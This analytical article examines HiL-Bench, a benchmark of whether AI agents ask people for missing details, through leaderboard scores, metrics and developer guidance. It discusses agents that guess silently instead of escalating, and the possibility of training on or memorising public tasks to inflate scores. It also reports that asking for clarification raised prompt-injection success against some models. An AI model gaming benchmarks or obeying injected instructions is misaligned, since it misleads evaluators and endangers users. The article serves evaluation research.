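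The transfer is evidence that the model didn't just memorise which column names or business terms to ask about, but it could still have learned another simple lesson. Both kinds of task have three to five blockers, the same ask_human tool, and the same Llama model deciding which questions count. A model could learn on SQL tasks that asking several specific questions works in this harness, then do the same on software tasks. Question precision also rose when the training and test tasks were of the same kind, so the model did more than ask indiscriminately, though it may partly have learned what wording Llama accepts.

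Testing the trained model on complete tasks would help to show whether it had learned to recognise gaps or just to ask every time, since a model that recognised gaps would mostly ask nothing. The reward would need little change for this, because each question about a complete task would lower the score by 0.1. The experiment also lacked a comparison model trained only to pass tasks, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from rewarding questions and how much from practice in the harness.

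Other research gives reasons to include complete tasks in training. Chen, Hayashi and colleagues' agent completed fewer feasible tasks after tuning that rewarded only correct stopping. Similarly, a model trained only on tasks with blockers might learn to interrupt people who had already given it everything it needed. Training against a program can't fully prepare a model for people, who answered fewer questions from the trained assistant in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*.

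### The ranking on 5 December 2026

Trinh and colleagues maintain a public ranking of models on HiL-Bench. Their commentary on it still describes the spring results, with Claude Opus 4.6 in first place at 24%, but the ranking itself looks very different. These are some of the entries from 5 December:

| Rank | Model | Score (%) | Equivalent number of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Muse Wonder 1.0 | 79.67 | 239 of 300 |
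| 2 | Claude Fable 5.2 (medium effort) | 77.33 | 232 of 300 |
| 3 | Grok 4.7 | 76.00 | 228 of 300 |
| 4 | Muse Ember 1.0 | 74.00 | 222 of 300 |
| 5 | GPT-6.1 Terra (medium effort) | 68.00 | 204 of 300 |
| 7 | MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 65.67 | 197 of 300 |
| 8 | GPT-6 Astra | 65.32 | 194 of 297 |
| 10 | Gemini 4 Argon (medium effort) | 62.00 | 186 of 300 |
| 16 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.00 | 177 of 300 |
| 35 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.33 | 97 of 300 |
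| 41 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 4.33 | 13 of 300 |

The ranking gives each model one unlabeled score, and the commentary describes both pass@3 and Ask-F1. The scores are almost certainly pass@3. Most equal a whole number of tasks out of 300, and the rest fit slightly smaller totals, such as 297 or 299, or the 200 public tasks. Ask-F1 would rarely produce such fractions. The published margins of error also match a standard formula for a pass rate over that many tasks. GPT-5.4's score of 9.67% is close to its spring pass@3 of 9% and far from its Ask-F1 of 34%.

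The order of the top three models is uncertain. Muse Wonder, from Meta, passed seven more tasks than Fable 5.2 and 11 more than Grok 4.7, and its score has a margin of error of about four points. A rerun could easily put any of the three first. The 47-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is far too large for a rerun to reverse.

### Old models with new scores

Some of the models tested in the spring now score much higher, although they are nominally the same models in the same harness. Scores for other models have barely changed.

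| Model | Blocker recall in spring (%) | Pass@3 in spring (%) | Score in December (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 53 | 29 | 39.67 | +11 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50 | 27 | 41.67 | +15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 24 | 38.33 | +14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48 | 20 | 35.33 | +15 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 29 | 15 | 18.67 | +4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 25 | 9 | 9.67 | +1 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 18 | 4 | 4.33 | 0 |
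| MiniMax-M2.5 | 12 | 7 | 6.33 | −1 |

Opus 4.6 went from 73 passes to 115, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 61 to 106. Chance can't plausibly explain such large changes in several models at once. Trinh and colleagues don't explain them, but something about the tests has probably changed.

Scores rose by 11 points or more for the four models that had settled about half of the blockers in the spring, and by at most four points for the four that had settled less than a third. The r^k calculation predicts this pattern if a change raised the share of blockers that every model settled by the same proportion. With 3.77 blockers per task, raising Opus 4.6's recall by a fifth, from 49% to 59%, would raise its predicted pass@3 from 19% to 35%. The same proportional rise for GPT-5.4, from 25% to 30%, would add less than two points, because most tasks would still have unsettled blockers.

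The scores may have risen because the answering tool now rejects fewer good questions. Scale may also have raised the step limit, which would help Claude more than GPT-5.4, because Claude often ran out of steps while GPT-5.4 worked quickly and used few tokens. Corrected tasks or tests could also help some agents more than others, because only agents that already had the answers would benefit. Developers may also have updated some models without renaming them. The scores alone don't show which of these happened.

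Whatever the cause, comparing 24% in the spring with 80% in December exaggerates how much models improved. The change in Opus 4.6's own score accounts for 14 of those 56 points. The like-for-like improvement, from Opus 4.6 to Muse Wonder, is still very large, at about 41 points, if Scale tested both under the same revised conditions.

### How much of the gap could remain

Trinh and colleagues haven't published full-information scores for the new models, so nobody can calculate the models' judgment gaps. Opus 4.6's full-information score of 80% is no substitute, because Muse Wonder matched it with the details withheld and would presumably do better with everything supplied.

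Muse Wonder's missing score, the one with full information, can't exceed 100%, however, so its judgment gap is at most about 20 points. If it would pass 90% of tasks with full information, the gap is ten points. Even in the worst case, the best model's gap is less than half the gap of about 56 points across all tasks that the first tests found for Opus 4.6 in the spring.

The ranking also lacks blocker recall, question precision and question counts for the new models. By the r^k calculation, a pass@3 of 79.67% corresponds to resolving about 79% of the blockers. The true figure may be lower if the model guessed some of the answers. Scale hasn't published the no-tool pass rate, which would show how often the model can guess correctly.

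### Better models or better questions

A more capable model makes fewer mistakes in code and queries, so it should pass more HiL-Bench tasks even if it asks no better than before. This can explain only part of the rise. Opus 4.6 already passed 80% of the tasks with full information, so a model that never made such mistakes would pass at most a quarter more. Applied to its revised score, that is an increase from 38% to about 48%. The remaining 32 points up to Muse Wonder's score must come from settling more blockers, using the answers better or guessing more successfully. (This is a rough estimate, since it assumes that an agent with all the answers is as likely to succeed as one that had them from the start.)

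Scores on ordinary coding tests support a similar conclusion. Revelo's *Code Index* ranks models on three private sets of coding tasks, and eight of its leading entries also appear in the HiL-Bench ranking.

| Model | Code Index score | HiL-Bench score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 48.3 | 57.00 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 45.0 | 65.32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 42.8 | 56.33 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39.4 | 32.33 |
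| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 38.9 | 61.33 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 36.7 | 41.47 |
| Kimi K3 | 36.1 | 42.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 35.6 | 35.33 |

The three models with the highest coding scores all scored above 55% on HiL-Bench, and three of the other five scored below 42%, so coding ability probably matters. But GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had nearly the same coding score, and DeepSeek passed almost twice as many HiL-Bench tasks, a difference of 29 points. Revelo ran models in different harnesses, which makes small differences unreliable, but a difference this large needs another explanation.

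Results on general agent work suggest the same. Gemini 4 Carbon came first on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, completing 45.9% of its 122 long professional tasks. GPT-6.1 Terra completed 41.8%, five fewer tasks. But on HiL-Bench, Terra led Carbon by almost 18 points. Carbon ran at high reasoning effort on *Agents' Last Exam* and medium on HiL-Bench, which may explain some of the reversal.

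Reasoning effort is a setting for how much a model thinks before it acts. More thinking might help an agent notice that two requirements conflict, or it might lead the agent to justify a guess. The HiL-Bench ranking can't show which, because it lists no model at two effort levels and omits the level for many entries. High effort isn't enough to ensure a high score, since Mistral Large 4 scored 35% at the high setting while Fable 5.2 scored 77% at medium.

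Scores have not risen steadily with each new version. Claude Opus 4.8 scored six points below Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored seven below GPT-5.5. Then Claude Fable rose from 56% with version 5 to 77% with version 5.2, and MiniMax rose from 38% with M3 to 66% with M3.1 Flash. Jumps this large between related versions may have come from developers starting to train models to ask, or to do something similar. They could also have come from a general improvement in following instructions, since the harness tells the agent to ask when it can't find what it needs.

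### Evidence of training for asking

The Qwen experiment shows that a developer could raise scores this way, but there is little evidence that developers did so. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), the October announcement of the top-ranked model, emphasises two features, Active Memory and Active Focus. Meta describes them as ways to keep track of what matters to the user and work diligently towards the user's goals. Keeping track of a user's needs might well help an agent notice that information is missing, but working diligently could just as easily mean carrying on without asking.

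Meta's earlier *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026) shows that the company was at least testing related behaviour. Its capability benchmarks include OSWorld 2.0, a set of 108 long computer tasks, some of which require the agent to ask the user something. They don't include HiL-Bench. The report also gives results for "risk escalation" in coding agents on a test called SAVE-Bench, where Muse Spark 1.1 scored 90.7, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.9 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 17.8.

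Those results don't predict HiL-Bench scores. Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both score 35.33% on HiL-Bench, although their SAVE-Bench scores differ by 68 points. Whatever training produced that difference doesn't seem to have carried over to asking about missing details.

SWE-2 is a more direct example of what further training can do. Cognition made it by giving Kimi K3 additional reinforcement learning for long software tasks, according to LLM Reference's *SWE-2* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 42.67% on HiL-Bench and SWE-2 scored 61.50%. But SWE-2 ran in Cognition's own harness, Devin, apparently only on the public tasks. Training may not account for all of the roughly 19-point gain, since Scale Labs got a larger gain from GPT-5.5 in Codex without retraining it. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 61.33% in SWE-agent, almost the same as SWE-2, so a model evidently doesn't need Devin to reach that score.

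Some models may have learned to ask for missing information only in particular settings. GLM-5.3 Flash passed 56% of HiL-Bench tasks but asked almost no questions in Tang and colleagues' planning tasks. A model with a general sense of when to ask should have done better there.

The two tests differ in more than subject matter, though. HiL-Bench instructs agents to ask for what they can't find, while Tang and colleagues' agents could revise a rejected plan, which makes a first guess less risky. GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which scored 62% and 61% on HiL-Bench, did question the operator regularly. The contrast in GLM's behaviour is therefore a reason to test new models in unfamiliar settings, but it isn't enough evidence to conclude that developers trained them for HiL-Bench.

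### Exposure to the public tasks

Running the 200 public tasks presumably requires the recorded answers too, and a model might see these in its training data by accident. A developer could also deliberately train on the public tasks, using the reward that Trinh and colleagues describe. The public set has 100 tasks of each kind, nearly as many as the 120 that Qwen trained on.

Exposure to the public tasks could raise the overall score a lot. If a model had memorised all 200 of them but passed the private ones at Opus 4.6's current rate of 38%, it would pass 238 tasks, or 79%, which is almost exactly Muse Wonder's score. Nothing indicates that this happened, and memorising every answer would be unusual, but the published total can't rule it out. Separate scores for the public and private tasks could, because a model that had memorised answers would do much worse on the private set, while one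 that had learned to ask well should do about equally well on both.

Those separate scores matter more because of Meta's ties to Scale. *Life After Llama*, an article on Meta's change of strategy, reports that Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% stake in Scale in June 2025 and made Scale's cofounder Alexandr Wang its chief AI officer. Meta also reorganised its AI work after critics alleged that benchmark answers had contaminated the training data for an earlier model, Llama 4. Four Meta models are now in the top 15 on HiL-Bench, with three of them in first, fourth and sixth place.

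There is no evidence that Meta had access to the private tasks. Claude Fable 5.2 and Grok 4.7, made by two competitors, scored within four points of Muse Wonder, so a model evidently doesn't need Meta's connection to Scale to do this well.

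## Whether the score gap measures judgment

In the first HiL-Bench tests, every model solved most tasks when it had all the information. When the models had to decide what to ask, none came near its full-information score, even though each had a working tool for asking. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the models have "the skill to code and the mechanism to escalate" but lack the judgment to use that mechanism well.

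The score gap may measure more than judgment. Lack of skill can't explain the failures, because the same models pass when they have the answers, and neither can lack of a way to ask, because the harness provides one. That leaves judgment as the explanation only if nothing else differs between the two conditions. With full information, the agent also gets every answer before it has written anything, and it never has to phrase a question that a program will accept.

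Trinh and colleagues also call an agent lucky if it succeeds without asking. That is fair on HiL-Bench, where the annotators chose details that are hard to guess, but it isn't true of agents in general. Qwen 3 Coder used its knowledge of internet standards to repair the two-digit-year fault in Ambig-SWE without asking.

### What the argument assumes

An answer may help an agent less halfway through a task than at the start. In Gulati and colleagues' experiments, late answers helped much less than early ones. Agents can discover many HiL-Bench blockers only after starting work, so even an agent with perfect judgment would get some answers late and have to redo part of its work. Nobody has measured how much this affects performance on HiL-Bench.

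The argument also depends on the answering tool accepting reasonable questions, but the tool rejects about 9% of them. If rejections are random, rewording each rejected question once raises an agent's chance of getting all four answers from 69% to about 97%. Rejections therefore can't explain the gaps of 51 to 81 points in the first tests. The best current model's remaining gap is at most about 20 points, and rejections could explain a good part of it.

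Finally, a blocker has to be something a competent person would ask about. The annotators' rules on realism and contrived gaps are meant to ensure this, and auditors checked every task. But the auditors reviewed blockers that someone had already written down. It is much easier to agree that "quick" needs a threshold once someone has pointed it out than to notice this while writing a query.

A direct check would give the tasks to engineers and analysts who hadn't seen them, with the same files and answering tool. Trinh and colleagues report no such human baseline, and neither do Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) in a comparable healthcare test, *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents*. In that test, small open models chose between answering a request, asking for clarification, declining and handing over to a person. One author decided which choices were correct, and no clinician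 reviewed those decisions. The nearest human evidence is from Rao and Daumé's study of forum posts, in which experts seldom agreed on the best question.

People might score lower than expected. By the r^k calculation, an engineer who settled 90% of the blockers would complete only about 67% of the tasks in a single attempt. A fair comparison would also need to account for the models' three attempts. The models' early scores would look as poor as Trinh and colleagues suggest if engineers settled nearly all the blockers. But if engineers settled 60%, Claude Opus 4.6 would already have matched them on SQL, and the benchmark would be measuring something that people also find hard.

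### Three explanations for the lost passes

The agent may not notice that anything is missing. GPT-5.3-Codex, which asked about one question per SQL task, may be an example. The healthcare test gives a cleaner comparison because its complete and incomplete episodes are otherwise the same. Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, chose acceptably in 91% of complete episodes, 9% of those with a missing fact and none of those with conflicting sources. For Qwen3.5-9B, the largest model tested, the corresponding figures were 97%, 69% and 78%. The models' average stated confidence was between 83% and 95%, and hardly differed between right and wrong decisions. Zheng and colleagues didn't test any leading commercial models, so these results show that the problem exists, but not how common it is in the models on HiL-Bench.

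If agents fail because they can't tell that information is missing, encouraging them to ask should lead to more questions but not better-targeted ones. Llama 3.1 70B behaved this way in Ambig-SWE.

The agent may also notice that information is missing but finish alone because it has learned or been instructed to. The best evidence is GPT-5.5's rise from 7% to 53% in Codex after Scale Labs changed its instructions and question tool. Some users write their own instructions to counter this tendency. In *Proceed Without Asking*, Milco tells an agent that asking is "conforming behavior, not a failure to make progress" and that an action isn't authorised merely because it is reversible. This is one user's workaround, but it would be unnecessary if the agent already asked readily.

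If agents don't ask because they prefer to finish alone, new instructions or rewards should make them ask more questions without lowering precision, and their written reasoning should mention the missing information before they guess. This explanation fits some models less well than others, since Claude Opus 4.7 reached only 15% in Claude Code after similar changes. It is also debatable whether such a preference is poor judgment. If an agent fills in missing information because its developer told it to keep working, the developer has decided when it should ask.

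The agent may instead get the answers and fail to use them. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 5% of software tasks, Grok-4.20 7%, Claude Opus 4.6 9% and Claude Opus 4.7 15%, although each settled 35% or 36% of the blockers. Gemini had the highest software score of the models tested with full information, so weak coding doesn't explain its low pass rate. Opus 4.7 may have used its answers better, or the blockers it settled may have been concentrated in fewer tasks, which would have let it complete more of those tasks.

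Unused answers can't be the main problem on SQL, though. The r^k calculation assumes that every answer leads to correct work, so agents that failed to use many answers should score below its predictions. Nine of the ten models in the April version of the HiL-Bench paper scored above the prediction on SQL, and Opus 4.7 almost matched it. Kimi K2.6 settled 43% of the SQL blockers, which predicts a pass rate of 10%, but its actual pass rate was 29%. Lucky guesses could hide some unused answers, but the large loss comes earlier, when agents fail to get the answers.

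### A control that would separate them

A fourth HiL-Bench condition could supply answers partway through a run without the agent asking for them, which none of the existing three does. For each blocker, annotators would mark where the agent could first discover it, such as the listing that shows seven similar rating columns. When an agent reached that point, the harness would add the recorded answer to the output. The agent wouldn't have to notice the gap, decide to ask or word the question, but it would still have to use an answer that arrived midway.

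This would split the judgment gap in two:

loss from late or unused answers = full-information pass rate − supplied-midway pass rate

loss from not getting the answers = supplied-midway pass rate − with-tool pass rate

Suppose an agent passes 90% of tasks with full information and 40% with the tool. If it passes 85% when the harness supplies each answer midway, 5 of the 50 missing points come from late or unused answers, and the other 45 come from not getting the answers. If it passes 50%, late or unused answers account for 40 points, and most of the gap has little to do with deciding when to ask. Gulati and colleagues used a similar design but delivered the missing detail at fixed fractions of a run rather than when the agent needed it.

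Supplying the answers can't show whether an agent overlooked a gap or chose not to ask about it. To find out, the experimenters could copy the run at the marked point, pause the copy, and have the agent list everything it needs to learn from the person who set the task. An agent that lists the threshold for "quick" can recognise the gap, even if it would have guessed in the original run. The request for a list may make the agent look harder, so the experimenters should also check whether its earlier reasoning mentioned the threshold. They would also need to repeat the test on tasks with no missing information, because an agent that always produces a long list will include some real gaps by chance.

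| Change to the test | If the agent can't see gaps | If it prefers to finish alone | If it can't use answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply each answer at the gap | Pass rate rises close to full information | Pass rate rises close to full information | Pass rate stays low |
| Pause and have the agent list what it needs to know | List omits the blocker | List includes the blocker | List includes the blocker |
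| Tell the agent that questions are welcome | More questions, poorly aimed | More questions, well aimed, and more passes | More blockers settled, few extra passes |

The three causes can occur together, so a real agent would probably produce a mixture of these results. Some agents would also never open the file that reveals a blocker. The experimenters should count those cases separately, because poor exploration is a different fault from the three causes.

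### What Ask-F1 leaves out

Ask-F1 measures questioning more directly than the pass rate does, but it treats a missed blocker and a wasted question as equally bad. This is easiest to see when no question repeats an earlier one, because the formula then becomes

Ask-F1 = 2 × settled ÷ (2 × settled + wasted questions + missed blockers).

One more wasted question lowers the score exactly as much as one more missed blocker. For most users the two are far from equal.

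Two agents with the same Ask-F1 of 64% can lose very different amounts of time. In a hypothetical task with four blockers, each missed blocker causes 60 minutes of rework and each question takes 3 minutes. An agent with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.5 settles two blockers with 2.2 questions on average, so it loses 2 × 60 + 2.2 × 3, or about 127 minutes. An agent with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.9 settles 3.6 blockers with 7.2 questions on average, so it loses 0.4 × 60 + 7.2 × 3, or about 46 minutes.

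The agent that asks less loses less time overall only if each question takes more than about 19 minutes. The agent that asks more also comes out ahead when rework isn't added up for each blocker. If missing one or more blockers adds a flat 60 minutes, and an agent has the same chance of settling each blocker, the agent that asks less loses about 63 minutes on average and the other loses about 42.

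The same costs change the order of the models in the first HiL-Bench tests on software tasks.

| Model | Ask-F1 (%) | Blockers missed per task | Questions per task | Cost per task (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.1 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 144 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.6 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 161 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 33.2 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 167 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29.9 | 2.3 | 4.7 | 153 |

Claude has the worst Ask-F1, but its mistakes waste the second-least time, because its unnecessary questions take much less time than the extra blockers the GPT models missed. But the order depends on the assumed times. If a question takes more than about five and a half minutes, GPT-5.4 wastes less time than Claude.

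In Zheng and colleagues' scoring, an agent gains one point for each episode in which it correctly decides whether to hand over, loses one for an unnecessary handover and loses five for a missed one. They also tried penalties from one to 20 points for a missed handover. In a separate condition with the same episodes, simple rules could override the model's choice when the text contained signs of missing information, conflict or medical danger.

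Qwen3.5-9B's results with and without the rules show why the size of the penalty for a missed handover matters. Without the rules, the model made 68 of the 100 necessary handovers and 4 unnecessary ones. With them, it made 76 and 16. An F1 score for these handovers would be 79% in both cases. With a one-point penalty for a missed handover, the model scores slightly higher without the rules (0.775 points per episode against 0.750). At two points the scores are equal, and at five the model scores higher with the rules (0.450 against 0.375). The gain at five points disappears if the comparison includes only episodes with a single acceptable action, so it is weak evidence for the rules, but the size of the penalty can change the ranking in any test of this kind.

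The rules also show that an agent can get better at handing over on a particular test by responding to its wording, without any general ability to recognise when it needs help. They search the text for fixed phrases. In a separate check, they caught all 30 phrases their designers had in mind but none of 30 rewordings, such as "dyspnea" for "shortness of breath". They still improved the five-point score of all five models on the main benchmark.

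No single penalty is right for every setting. Zheng and colleagues say their five-to-one ratio doesn't estimate clinical harm, and they recommend that the clinicians responsible for a system set the costs. HiL-Bench could report results at several ratios, as that study did, so readers could choose the one closest to their own work.

### Other costs of a question

Three minutes may be enough to read and answer a question, but it doesn't include the interruption to the person's work or the time the agent spends waiting. In the four-blocker example, the agent that asked more was the better choice as long as each question took less than 19 minutes. If the user takes half an hour to notice each question, and nothing else can continue in the meantime, the agent that asked less is better. Collecting several questions into one message would reduce the delay, but HiL-Bench's tool answers at most one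 blocker per question.

Unnecessary questions can also make later ones less effective, because people may stop reading them. In the healthcare test, one rule for detecting a numb arm matched the words "pharmacy, lot number", which contain "arm" and "numb". Zheng and colleagues warn that such false alarms divert clinicians from other work and can lead to alert fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to warnings.

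Asking also gives an attacker another opportunity to give the agent malicious instructions. *ASPI* (Sehwag, Shan and colleagues, 2026), another Scale AI benchmark, found that ten models became more likely to follow such instructions when they asked for clarification. The success rate of attacks on OpenAI's o3 rose from 1.8% to 34.0%. HiL-Bench's tool returns only the recorded answers, so its scores don't include this risk. The risk matters most for agents that can send money or private data.

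### What developers tell their models

Developers' published guidance mostly supports asking selectively. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, already told them to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals and to ask questions "as appropriate". In its example of a misunderstanding, a user says "clean up my desktop" and loses all their files. Even so, the GPT models in the first HiL-Bench tests asked few questions, and OpenAI's default instructions for Codex favoured acting first.

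OpenAI published a reorganised version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to what people intend. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the new guidance on ambiguity is that a model should cover the plausible meanings of a request if it can, and ask for clarification or offer a safer alternative as needed, rather than privately deciding what somebody "really" wants.

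A section on memories, files and other context is more specific, according to *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a report by the German technology site KIberblick. When something is unclear or sensitive, or an action is costly, the model should state its assumption or ask rather than decide silently. For example, an agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user before paying one whose bank details have changed. That case is easy, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little help with difficult ones. KIberblick also notes that OpenAI acknowledges its deployed models don't yet fully follow the document.

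Anthropic's guidance on asking questions varies by product. The chat instructions in Anthropic's *System prompts* state that Claude "doesn't always ask questions" in general conversation and tries to ask no more than one per response. In Claude Code, the default auto mode discourages Claude from stopping to ask. A model that follows either instruction closely would ask less than HiL-Bench requires.

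HiL-Bench also gives no credit for two of the alternatives in OpenAI's guidance, covering the plausible meanings and stating an assumption. If a task required a single count of pit stops with a threshold of 22 seconds, an agent would fail if it reported counts for several thresholds or wrote "I counted stops under 25 seconds." Yet a clear note might let the user correct the query in five minutes and avoid an hour of rework. For an agent that is 70% sure of its threshold, guessing would then lose 1.5 minutes on average, less than the three minutes needed to ask. A note is much less useful after a payment to the wrong bank account, because the money may be impossible to recover.
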